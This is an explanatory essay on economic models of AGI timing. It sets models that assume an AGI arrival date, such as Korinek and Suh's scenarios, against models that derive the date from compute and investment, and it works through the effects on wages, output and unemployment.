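# Models that assume when AGI arrives and models that derive it

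## The difference between assuming a date and deriving it

Economists who study artificial general intelligence (AGI) build two kinds of model. In a conditional scenario model, the modeller chooses when AGI arrives, or how fast AI progresses, and works out what follows for output, wages and employment. In an endogenous-timing model, the modeller chooses other quantities, such as the computing power AGI would need and investors' willingness to pay for it, and calculates the arrival date from them. Both kinds produce charts with years along the bottom axis, so a reader can easily mistake an assumed year for a calculated one.

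Here, AGI means AI that can perform every task humans perform at work. Korinek and Suh (2024) define it similarly in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, and in such models AGI arrives when work is fully automated. Some economists, such as Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, limit the term to cognitive tasks, which leaves out much of what a plumber does.

A variable is exogenous if the modeller sets it, and endogenous if the model's equations determine it. Ouliaris, in *Economic Models*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives tax rates and the weather as typical exogenous inputs. Whether a variable is exogenous depends on the model. Rainfall, for example, is exogenous in a model of the wheat price but endogenous in a model of the climate. Likewise, a model can take the date AGI arrives as an input or derive it from its equations.

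### Tasks, compute and research

Most of these models use task-based production, in which output comes from many tasks and either labour or capital (machines, including computers) performs each one. Automation means that machines become able to do a task that only workers could do before.

How much this raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, scarce tasks limit total output. Korinek and Suh use 0.5 in their simulations, as does *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). At that value, an economy with two equally important blocks of tasks, performed in amounts a and b, has output Y given by 1/Y = 0.5/a + 0.5/b. Suppose a, b and therefore Y all start at 1. If machines take over the first block and do ten times as much of it, output rises only to 1.8. However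 much of it they do, output cannot exceed 2, because the human block has not grown. If the displaced workers moved to the human block and doubled it, the ceiling would be 4. If 99 percent of tasks are automated and no more human work goes into the rest, the ceiling is 100 times the starting level. If all tasks are automated, there is no ceiling, which is why the last few tasks, and the date when machines master them, matter so much in this literature.

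Work may not divide neatly into separate tasks. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell recounted an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to write an email explaining an argument and then discuss it on a video call. A language model could have written the email faster, but Mishkin would then have had to learn the model's wording before the call, so writing the email without the model was quicker overall. If much work is like this, Trammell argued, the effects of automation will come later and more suddenly than task-based models imply.

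Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains of better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the old level of performance with half the computation, effective compute has doubled with no new chips. Studies cited in *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's model of AI and growth, find that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, so efficiency grows 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Together, these two trends multiply effective compute by roughly 8 to 13 times a year.

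Algorithmic progress may depend on hardware, although that multiplication treats the two as separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. Developers at the frontier gained by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers saw gains closer to those from hardware alone. If so, a shortage of chips or power would slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware growth.

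The remaining idea concerns where better technology comes from. In the Solow-Swan growth model of 1956, technology improves at a rate that the economist simply supplies, a treatment that *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes as a black box. Later theories of endogenous growth made it the result of research and education. Semi-endogenous growth, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, adds that new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates:

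growth rate of technology = θ × (research effort)^λ ÷ (technology already reached)^φ

Here θ, λ and φ are positive constants. As technology improves, the divisor grows, so research effort has to keep rising to hold the growth rate steady. In the same interview, Trammell cited the 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which found that over the past century research inputs had to grow three times as fast as the productivity they produced. At that ratio, 2 percent productivity growth takes 6 percent more research every year. If research effort doubled once and then resumed its old growth rate, technology would end up about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, but its long-run growth rate would not change. If AI can do the research, research effort can grow as fast as society can build computers, rather than only as fast as it can train scientists.

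### A toy model of the date

One equation is enough to show how the date can turn from an input into a result. Suppose that AGI arrives when effective compute reaches M times today's level, and that effective compute grows by a factor G every year. After T years it has grown by G multiplied by itself T times, so the arrival time is

T = ln M / ln G

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. With M = 1,000 and G = 4, AGI arrives in 5.0 years. With slower growth, G = 2.5, it arrives in 7.5 years. With M = 1,000,000 and G = 4, it arrives in 10.0 years, because squaring the requirement M doubles the wait.

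Because the date depends on the logarithm of M, errors in M have a limited effect on it. At G = 4, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only 1.7 years. But guesses about the requirement differ by much more than a factor of ten. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a LessWrong post, revised two inputs to researcher Tom Davidson's compute-based model. It raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 to about 12 times a year. It also cut the training requirement for AGI from 10^36 operations to about 10^32, on the grounds that AI could already do roughly 1 to 10 percent of the tasks in AI research. That 10,000-fold cut equals ten years of growth at the old rate and less than four at the new one. Together, the two changes brought the model's date for full automation to around 2030.

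Endogeneity comes in degrees, and the toy model has room for three of them.

| Level | What the modeller assumes | What the model yields | Toy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The date T | Growth and wages before and after T | T = 5, by choice |
| Two | The requirement M and the yearly factor G | T, and then growth and wages | M = 1,000 and G = 4 give T = 5.0 |
| Three | M, and rules for investment and research | G in each year, T, growth and wages, all together | M = 1,000, with G falling from 4 to 2 after three years, gives T = 7.0 |

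In the level-three example, suppose the yearly factor of 4 consists of a doubling of spending on computers and a doubling of what each dollar buys. After three years, effective compute is 64 times today's. If investors then refuse to raise spending further, G drops to 2 and reaching 1,000 times today's level takes four more years instead of two, so AGI arrives after seven years. If early automation instead enriches the economy so much that spending triples each year from then on, G rises to 6 and AGI arrives after 4.5 years. The compute requirement is the same in both cases, so the gap of two and a half years comes entirely from investment.

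M stays an assumption at all three levels. Even in GATE, in which investment is chosen inside the model, the user still has to enter the effective compute needed for full automation. (The GATE paper writes T for this requirement, which invites confusion with a date.)

A model can also contain a threshold and still belong at level one, if the modeller chose the arrival date first and set the threshold to match. Korinek and Suh let an index of automation grow at a set rate until it passes the most complex task that humans do, but they choose the spread of tasks so that the index gets there in 20 years in one scenario and in 5 in another. In the terms of the toy model, they fix T and G and solve for M. With G = 4, a wait of 20 years would imply a requirement of about a trillion times today's effective compute. That figure follows from the chosen date and isn't an estimate of what AGI requires.

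### Which way the arrows run

When the modeller assumes the date, causation runs one way, from AI to the economy. A recession, a tax on chips or a doubling of investment may change what AGI does to wages, but none of them changes when it arrives. The same holds at level two as long as G is fixed. A government therefore cannot use these models to find out whether a tax on computing power would delay AGI. The advantage of such models is that errors in forecasts of computing power do not affect their findings about wages.

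At level three, AI progress and the economy affect each other. Investment buys effective compute, which allows AI to do more tasks. This automation raises output, which pays for more investment. The modeller therefore needs more assumptions, about who invests and why, how fast chip factories can expand, and how quickly research on chips and algorithms runs into diminishing returns. Through the feedback, an error in any of these affects later investment, automation and output.

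The economy can affect when automation arrives without acting through computing power. Trammell and Korinek first treat transformative AI as an outside event, then show how automation can follow from rising wages. Suppose engineers can already build a robot that does any job, at a fixed cost. Nobody builds one while workers are cheaper. As the economy accumulates equipment, wages rise until the robot is worth building. With capital earning a third of income, that happens in their model once the equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot. For example, if a robot costs eight times as much as the equipment a worker uses today, equipment per worker must quadruple, which takes 70 years at 2 percent growth a year. Economics alone determines the date in this case, because the robot could do every job from the start. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation should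 come eventually even without rapid progress in AI, provided that machines can do all work at some cost.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast has the form "if AGI arrives in year T, wages will do this". An unconditional forecast is what the forecaster expects, all possibilities considered. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* contains both, from the same people. Economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 expected US output to be growing at 2.5 percent a year in 2050. When asked to suppose a rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks by 2030, they forecast 3.5 percent. Quoting the 3.5 percent as "what economists expect" leaves out the condition, a scenario to which they gave a probability of 14 percent.

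Models that assume an AGI date make forecasts that are conditional on that date. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. Models that derive the date are also conditional, but on their inputs. They show that AGI arrives in year T if the requirement is M and investors behave as assumed. In its guide to GATE, Epoch AI calls the model's outputs conditional forecasts and warns readers not to take them for Epoch AI's own expectations. An unconditional date requires probabilities for the inputs, which have to come from outside the model.

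Survey results about AGI can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that before 2100 most of the survey's panel would agree that AGI exists. The median year was 2050, assuming this happens at all. Someone who held exactly those two views would put the chance by 2050 at 40 percent and would place the even-odds date some years later.

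### Capability, adoption, full automation and explosion

Much confusion about "the date of AGI" comes from treating four events as one. Technical capability arrives when some AI system can do the work. Adoption is the spread of its use through firms and offices. Full automation, in the strict sense used in the models, requires that machines can do every task and that nothing keeps people doing the old ones. In a growth explosion, the growth rate of output keeps rising.

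Even specialists may confuse the date when machines could do all human work with the date when they will be adopted to do it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from autumn 2023 that asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the answers did not reach 50% until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents still considered adoption when answering the question about occupations. They also suggest that other differences between the questions may explain the gap, since only the one about tasks told respondents to assume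 no major disruption to science, and only the one about occupations followed questions about specific jobs. The 69-year gap is therefore good evidence that wording affects the dates researchers give, but it is not a reliable estimate of how long adoption takes.

Cost also separates the two events. The 2026 expert survey counted a system as AGI if it outperformed strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a human. Few employers would replace workers with a system that cost five times their wages. Korinek and colleagues make the distinction explicit by using one input for the share of tasks that AI affects and another for how widely firms use it on those tasks. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study made the same distinction. They expected large advances in AI by 2030 but little change in growth, and several pointed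 to the decades that passed between the spread of electricity and its effect on productivity.

People can also choose to delay full automation. Korinek and Suh consider a society that reserves some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for humans even after machines can do them. Enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing.

Explosive growth can come before full automation, or never. Trammell and Korinek describe its mechanism as robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, growth after AGI instead settles at a constant 18 percent a year, enough to double output about every four years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls any growth above 30 percent a year "explosive". It reports that GATE reaches this rate with about 50 to 70 percent of tasks automated, and may pass 20 percent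 growth with only 30 percent automated. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), simulates an economy in which AI automates all research on software and just 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Output approaches infinity within six years, even though people still do most of the work.

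## Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which the date is assumed

Korinek and Suh asked what happens to output and wages as machines take over increasingly complex work, possibly all of it. Readers can work through most of the equations in their 2024 model with a calculator to see which results come from the economics and which from the year chosen for full automation.

### Tasks, complexity and the automation index

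Work in the model consists of many small tasks. Each task has a complexity, which is roughly the amount of computation needed to do it. The function Φ(i) gives the share of tasks whose complexity is at most i. For example, if Φ(1,000) = 0.7, then 70 percent of tasks have a complexity of 1,000 or less.

The automation index I is the complexity of the hardest task that machines can do. Either machines or workers can do the tasks below I, but only workers can do those above it. Φ(I), or Φ for short, is therefore the share of tasks open to machines, and 1 − Φ is the share that still needs people. The index grows exponentially from its starting value I0:

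I = I0 · e^(gt)

Here t is the number of years since the start and g is the growth rate. Korinek and Suh justify the exponential form with Moore's law (chip performance doubles about every two years) and similar regularities. Nothing else in the model affects g.

Whether machines can ever perform every task depends on the shape of Φ. Korinek (2023) sets out two views of the human brain in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*. If the brain's capabilities are effectively unbounded, workers can always move on to harder tasks, and Φ approaches 1 without reaching it. If there is a hardest task that people can do, Φ equals 1 as soon as the index passes that task, and AGI arrives.

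### When labour is scarce and when it is not

Let K be the amount of capital, L the amount of labour, A the level of productivity and σ the elasticity of substitution. K covers computers, robots and all other equipment, and the units are such that one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. As long as labour is scarce, output is

Y = A · [K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

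The term with K describes machines spread over the automated tasks, and the term with L describes workers spread over the rest. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, σ = 0.5 and L = 1, the formula shrinks to

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²]

Labour is scarce when each human task has fewer workers on it than each automated task has machines. That holds as long as Φ is below the threshold

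(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

Below the threshold, the wage w is higher than the return on capital R, because firms need workers for tasks that machines can't do. Above it, so few of those tasks remain that some workers take up tasks that machines can also do. Each worker then adds exactly as much output as a unit of capital, so both earn A, and output becomes A(K + L). Further automation no longer raises output, which grows only if capital does.

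The elasticity σ does not affect the threshold at which automation ends labour's scarcity, but it does affect the path of wages before that point. The threshold is 50 percent automation with one unit of capital per worker and 91 percent with ten. In Korinek and Suh's ten-unit case, with σ = 0.2, total wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time automation reaches the threshold, so wages would give little warning of the collapse.

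### Where the date enters

For the scenarios with AGI, Korinek and Suh use a bounded distribution:

Φ(i) = log i / log I_max

I_max is the complexity of the hardest human task, which makes it this model's version of the automation requirement. They then set it by the equation

I_max = I0 · e^(gT)

and choose T = 20 years for one scenario and T = 5 for the other. The index reaches I0 · e^(gT) after exactly T years, whatever else happens. Substituting both equations into Φ gives the path of automation:

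1 − Φ = (1 − Φ0) · (1 − t/T)

The human share of tasks falls in a straight line from its starting value, 1 − Φ0, to zero in year T. This path does not depend on the index's growth rate, g, because for a given starting share, a higher g raises I_max by just enough to leave T unchanged. If a forecaster learned that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast as everyone thought, these two scenarios would still give the same wages in every year unless the forecaster also changed T by hand. Saving, taxes, wages and chip prices don't affect T either, since none of them enters the equation for I or for I_max.

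The choice of T nevertheless implies a claim about how complex human tasks are. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, estimates that effective compute in frontier AI training grows about tenfold a year. If the automation index grows at that rate, the hardest human task is 100,000 times as complex as the hardest one machines can do at the start when T = 5, and 10^20 times as complex when T = 20. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would automate a further 7.8 percent of all tasks in the five-year scenario and 2.0 percent in the twenty-year one. In principle, someone could test these claims by counting tasks.

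By a rough test, neither distribution fits the history of automation. If the index had always grown at the same rate, the five-year distribution would put the first automated task less than eight years before the start, and the twenty-year distribution would put it 31 years before. Factories had machines long before either date.

### Hinton's range

The figures 5 and 20 come from Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner. In May 2023, Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). Korinek quotes him as expecting this in "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". Korinek and Suh turned the two ends of that range into two scenarios. The model leaves out Hinton's doubt about the range, because T is a single known number in each run.

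Korinek says openly that he takes AGI's arrival in the foreseeable future as given for the sake of clarity. In lecture slides from the same year, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) also assumes that machines will reach parity with brains in 5 to 20 years, adding that the direction is right even if the timeline proves premature. This is a fair defence of the findings about direction, but it does not justify statements about which year wages fall.

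Hinton was also talking about intelligence, while full automation in the model requires machines that can do every task, including physical ones. Korinek assumes that capable robots will follow soon after AGI, but notes that robots able to do any human task will probably take more than five years. If so, five years was too short for full automation, even if Hinton's lower figure was right about AI.

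Hinton, the source of the dates, has since revised his forecast. Fortune reports that he said in a later CBS interview that AGI could arrive in 10 years or less. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 Hinton conceded that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. A user who wants to keep following Hinton has to enter a new T but can leave the equations unchanged. The fast case in Korinek's slides had already become "3-5 years". The 2026 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues likewise take the path of AI capabilities as an input.

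In 2023 Korinek gave very loose probabilities for the scenarios, putting the chance of each of three cases at more than 10 percent: business as usual, AGI in 20 years, and AGI in five years. These minimums add up to about 30 percent and leave the rest unassigned, so they can't be used to calculate an expected arrival date.

### The four scenarios

All four of Korinek and Suh's simulations start from the same economy. Machines can do 60.8 percent of tasks, capital is 4.6, labour is 1 and productivity A is 0.5. The elasticity σ is 0.5 and capital wears out at a rate δ of 10 percent a year. Households discount the future at a rate ρ of 4 percent a year, and a parameter η, set to 2, measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. With these values, workers initially receive 66 percent of income.

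| Scenario | Assumed spread of task complexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit; machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | Output grows about 2 percent a year, and total wages roughly keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | Upper limit, which machines reach in year 20 | Wages grow slightly, then collapse before year 20; output growth settles at 18 percent a year |
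| Aggressive AGI | Upper limit, which machines reach in year 5 | Wages collapse after about 3 years; output growth takes off sooner and settles at 18 percent a year |
| Bout of automation | A mixture: a large block of tasks falls to machines quickly, but an endless tail stays human | Wages collapse early, labour becomes scarce again around year 9, and wages then grow |

AGI has an arrival date in only two of the four scenarios. In the bout-of-automation scenario, machines might take over most cognitive work within a few years while law or custom keeps other tasks for people. At first there are far more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Investment then increases the capital stock, which raises the threshold (K/L)/(1 + K/L) until it exceeds the share of automated tasks. Labour becomes scarce again, and the wage rises above A. An observer in year 4 would have trouble telling this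 economy from one on its way to AGI, where the fall in wages is permanent rather than temporary.

### The race between automation and capital

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output by putting plentiful capital to use on more tasks, and it crowds workers into fewer tasks. Investment helps workers, because more machines on the automated tasks make the remaining human work more valuable. While labour is scarce and the workforce constant, the net effect is

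wage growth = (1/σ) × (output growth − rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks)

In the two AGI scenarios, the human share shrinks at a rate of 1/(T − t), where T is the year AGI arrives. The rate starts at 5 percent a year for T = 20 and 20 percent a year for T = 5, and wages rise only if output grows faster than this. The rate reaches 50 percent a year two years before AGI and 100 percent one year before. Capital cannot keep up because the rate rises without limit. Wages are therefore certain to fall when the list of tasks is bounded, and T determines how many years of investment come first.

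With an unbounded list the race is closer. The human share then shrinks at a constant rate λg, where a larger λ means that complex tasks are rarer. The outcome depends on how λg compares with the fastest growth that capital can sustain, which is (A − ρ − δ)/η, or 18 percent a year with the parameters above. Proposition 7 of Korinek and Suh, which holds the saving rate at its long-run value, distinguishes three ranges:

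| Rate at which the human share shrinks (λg) | Long-run path of wages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to (1 − σ)(A − ρ − δ)/η, here 9 percent | Growth at λg/(1 − σ) | 1 percent gives wage growth of 2 percent |
| From there up to (A − ρ − δ)/η, here 18 percent | Growth at (1/σ) × [(A − ρ − δ)/η − λg] | 15 percent gives wage growth of 6 percent |
| Above 18 percent | Fall to A, with no growth afterwards | 20 percent gives a permanent collapse |

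The business-as-usual scenario belongs in the top row. Its familiar 2 percent growth follows from the assumed 1 percent rate of automation and σ = 0.5, so it isn't evidence that AI will leave growth unchanged. If we again assume that effective compute grows tenfold a year, this rate means that each tenfold increase automates only 1 percent of the tasks people still do.

In the middle range, wages rise steadily but more slowly than output, which grows at 18 percent, so labour's share of income must approach zero. The proposition has the share approaching one, which looks like a misprint.

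The bottom row matters most for the question of dates. In that scenario, wages collapse even though machines never master every task and AGI, as the model defines it, never arrives. A forecaster who is sure that some work will always need people therefore cannot rule out a collapse. Slow automation relative to investment protects wages, and in their abstract Korinek and Suh make endless wage growth depend on automation that "proceeds sufficiently slowly".

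Proposition 5 covers any path of the automation index and any distribution of tasks. It places wages between two limits:

F_L(K0, L, I) ≤ w ≤ F_L(K⁺, L, I)

F_L is what one more unit of labour adds to output. The lower limit holds capital at its starting amount, K0. The upper limit uses K⁺, the amount at which the return on capital has fallen to ρ + δ, or 14 percent, and households have no reason to save more. With the parameters above, the wage starts at 1.40, when the upper limit is 1.50. Halfway to T, the limits are 0.60 and about 4.3. At full automation, both equal A, which is 0.50. Saving behaviour therefore has a large effect on wages during the transition but doesn't affect the wage on the day AGI arrives.

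### When labour stops being scarce

The lower limit in Proposition 5 is easy to compute year by year, because capital stays at 4.6. Labour stops being scarce when automation reaches 4.6/5.6, or 82.1 percent. Automation starts at 60.8 percent, so it reaches that threshold after covering 21.3 of the 39.2 points left to full automation, which is 54 percent of the way to T. Labour therefore stops being scarce after 2.7 years if T = 5 and after 10.9 years if T = 20.

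| Year if T = 5 | Year if T = 20 | Tasks open to machines | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.8% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 70.6% | 2.57 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 80.4% | 2.79 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 2.7 | 10.9 | 82.1% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before the crossing, output rises by 31 percent, the wage falls by 64 percent, and labour's share of income drops from 66 to 18 percent. Machines master the last 18 percent of tasks, and so reach AGI, in the second half of the period. This changes neither output nor wages as long as capital stays fixed.

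Economic conditions can change when the crossing occurs, but not T. If the economy began with twice as much capital, the threshold would be 9.2/10.2, or 90.2 percent, and labour would stay scarce for 75 percent of the way to AGI. New investment during the transition also delays the crossing. With an illustrative capital growth rate of 5 percent a year, the crossing comes after about 3 years for T = 5 and about 15 years for T = 20. Labour stays scarce five times as long in the slower case, although AGI takes only four times as long to arrive, because capital has more time to accumulate before machines reach any given share of tasks.

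In the full simulations, households choose how much to save. Korinek and Suh report that wages grow slightly at first in the twenty-year scenario. Investment makes this growth possible; with fixed capital, the wage is already past its peak at 60.8 percent automation. Given the model's assumptions, 2.7 and 10.9 years are therefore the earliest possible crossings, and T is the latest.

### What depends on the date

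After full automation, growth settles at (A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 18 percent a year. T is not in the formula, so this rate is the same whether AGI takes five, 20 or 100 years. The rate depends on parameters that get much less attention than the date. One is A, the amount a unit of capital produces in a year once machines can do everything, which is assumed here to be half the capital's own worth. If A were 0.4, long-run growth would be 13 percent, and if it were 0.3, 8 percent. Growth of 18 percent also requires households to save 56 percent of output.

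The wage after AGI does not depend on T either. It stays at A while output grows, so labour's share keeps falling. If capital grew by 18 percent a year for ten years after the crossing in the table, that share would fall from 18 percent to about 4 percent. Whatever the value of T, wages fall to A either before full automation or when it occurs.

The year in which wages peak, the time available for changing taxes and benefits, and the amount of capital in place when AGI arrives all depend on T, the assumed number of years until AGI. A ministry could use the model to argue for planning worker support in advance, but not to argue that it has three years to do so, since that figure is about 60 percent of the five years assumed for T.

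Changing the date also has a simpler effect than changing the shape of the task list. Moving from T = 20 to T = 5 makes the same wage collapse happen sooner, while replacing the bounded list with an endless one can prevent the collapse or make it temporary. People who disagree about whether wages will fall permanently may therefore be disagreeing about the hardest human tasks, and knowing the year in which AI will match a typical office worker would not settle that disagreement.

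### Extensions that bear on timing

Several extensions of the basic model allow a delay between when machines become able to do a task and when they do it. The basic model has no such delay because capital can move immediately to any newly automated task. Korinek and Suh also consider capital that is specific to one kind of task, such as computing power. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a block of tasks, nobody has yet built the computers to do them, so people keep doing them. Wages fall as the computers are installed, then recover as investment continues after the last worker has left those tasks. How long this takes depends on saving. In this version, investment can therefore delay or hasten AI's effects, but it still doesn't affect what AI can do.

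The restriction is awkward because chips are a likely reason for AI progress to slow. Korinek lists regulation, organisational friction and bottlenecks in chip supply among the things that could hold back the rollout of AGI. He also advises policymakers to watch investment in research, talent and chips for signs of which scenario is unfolding.

Korinek and Suh account for jobs that society reserves for humans by adding another distribution, Ψ(I), the share of tasks that people allow machines to do. It can never exceed Φ(I). If Ψ lags behind Φ, full automation comes later than the technology permits. If Ψ always stays below 1, full automation never comes, and T is only the year in which it became technically possible.

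Adding a factor in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, lets the model derive the date when labour stops being scarce. Korinek and Suh add one that earns 10 percent of income to an economy with an endless list of human tasks, so AGI never arrives. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The 25 years follow from the pace of automation and from diminishing returns to capital, which cannot grow without limit when land does not. Growth eventually stops in this version, so the 18 percent growth rate no longer holds, and the wage settles at ρ + δ, or 0.14, instead of A. If AI can do research, growth instead explodes shortly after year 10 in their illustration, and wages rise with it. But that research improves only A. The automation index still grows at g, so AI researchers do not bring AGI any closer.

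Finally, Korinek and Suh let a government slow automation to maximise wage growth. Among policies that automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the best one automates 9 percent, the boundary between the top two rows of the table for Proposition 7, and wages then grow at 18 percent a year. In the twenty-year scenario, the government doesn't need to intervene until about year 14, because until then technology has automated fewer tasks than the policy would allow. In year 14 people still do 11.8 percent of all tasks, against 11.1 percent under the policy. After that the government has to slow automation, and the lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to nearly everything the economy could have produced. With T = 5, technology automates 20 percent of the human tasks in the first year alone, so a government following the same rule would have to intervene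 from the start.

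## Later scenario models: the economy to 2030 and after AGI

In their 2026 scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume how much of the economy's work AI performs each month until the start of 2030, rather than a date for AGI. Nothing in the model can change this pace, so the results are as conditional as Korinek and Suh's. The inputs are easier to check than an AGI date, because statistical agencies can count how many firms use AI this year, whereas nobody can yet measure the hardest task that humans do.

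### What a scenario consists of

The model sorts US workers into two groups. The 62 percent in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) form one group, and everyone else, from electricians to care assistants, forms the other. AI affects only the tasks in the cognitive group. Each scenario sets five quantities that describe AI and two that describe how quickly displaced workers find new jobs.

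| Value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of those tasks' instances that people or firms do with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per instance, in logs (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker instead of helping | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
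| Effectiveness of job search outside one's own group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

A task here is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is one contract review. A gain of 0.30 in logs raises an instance's productivity by 35 percent, 0.45 raises it by 57 percent, and 0.80 more than doubles it.

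All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it for 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. The first figure comes from data on how people use Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, whose research institute published the paper. The second is partly a judgement. The US Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, and Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because these firms use it for only some of their work. The 2030 values are assumptions.

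Between the two dates, m and d follow S-shaped curves. The curve for m approaches all cognitive work but never reaches it, so the model has no date on which AGI arrives. The closest equivalent is the point at which AI affects 99 percent of cognitive tasks. If we extend the curves beyond 2030, which Korinek and colleagues do not do, this happens by 2034 in the extreme scenario, by 2044 in the substantial one and by 2068 in the modest one. These years follow from the assumed values for 2030 and are not evidence about when AI will master office work. They also leave out physical work. The model does not include rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

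### From the paths to output, wages and unemployment

The affected share and diffusion always enter the equations as a product. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it for 40 percent of their instances, so it performs or assists with 12 percent of all the work that people did before. The resulting gain in the economy's overall productivity is approximately

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

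where 0.6 is the share of income that workers earn before AI. With the substantial values this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. Yet GDP ends up 8.3 percent above its path without AI. Most of the difference comes from investment. When AI takes over a task, the task needs computers instead of workers, and by 2030 the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been. Since capital earns about 40 percent of income, the extra capital adds a little over 5 points to GDP.

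How much of this gain reaches workers depends on how easily the economy can add capital. If investors supplied any amount at an unchanged return, the whole productivity gain would go to wages, which would rise by 5.5 percent in the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues assume instead that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what capital earns. Capital then becomes scarce, its owners keep part of the gain, and wages rise by only about 2 percent. Their 3 percent figure is half the long-run figure in earlier work by Ben Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, whose model economy takes decades to adjust.

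Unemployment comes from two delays. First, as AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms want fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. Each year the wage falls only half of the remaining way to the level at which firms would employ everyone, and meanwhile firms lay people off. Second, those people have trouble moving to the other group, where jobs are growing. In normal times, one in seven people who find a job switches groups, and from such data Korinek and colleagues calculate that searching outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. They assume that this falls to 4 percent in the extreme scenario, because a large part of a profession would be looking for work at once.

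| Start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
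| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that today's data cannot rule out any of them. The scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027 because they start from the same point and separate only as AI's reach and use begin to differ between them.

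In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their combined pay, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. To make up the cognitive workers' loss, the government would have to redistribute about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare.

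The wage results are less certain than they look in the table because they depend on how strongly the capital stock responds to returns. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.2 percent below its path without AI if that response is only a third as strong, and 30.1 percent above it if capital is available without limit. That range is far wider than the one across the three scenarios, so this parameter affects average pay more than the pace of AI does. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it has not been measured and does not vary across the scenarios.

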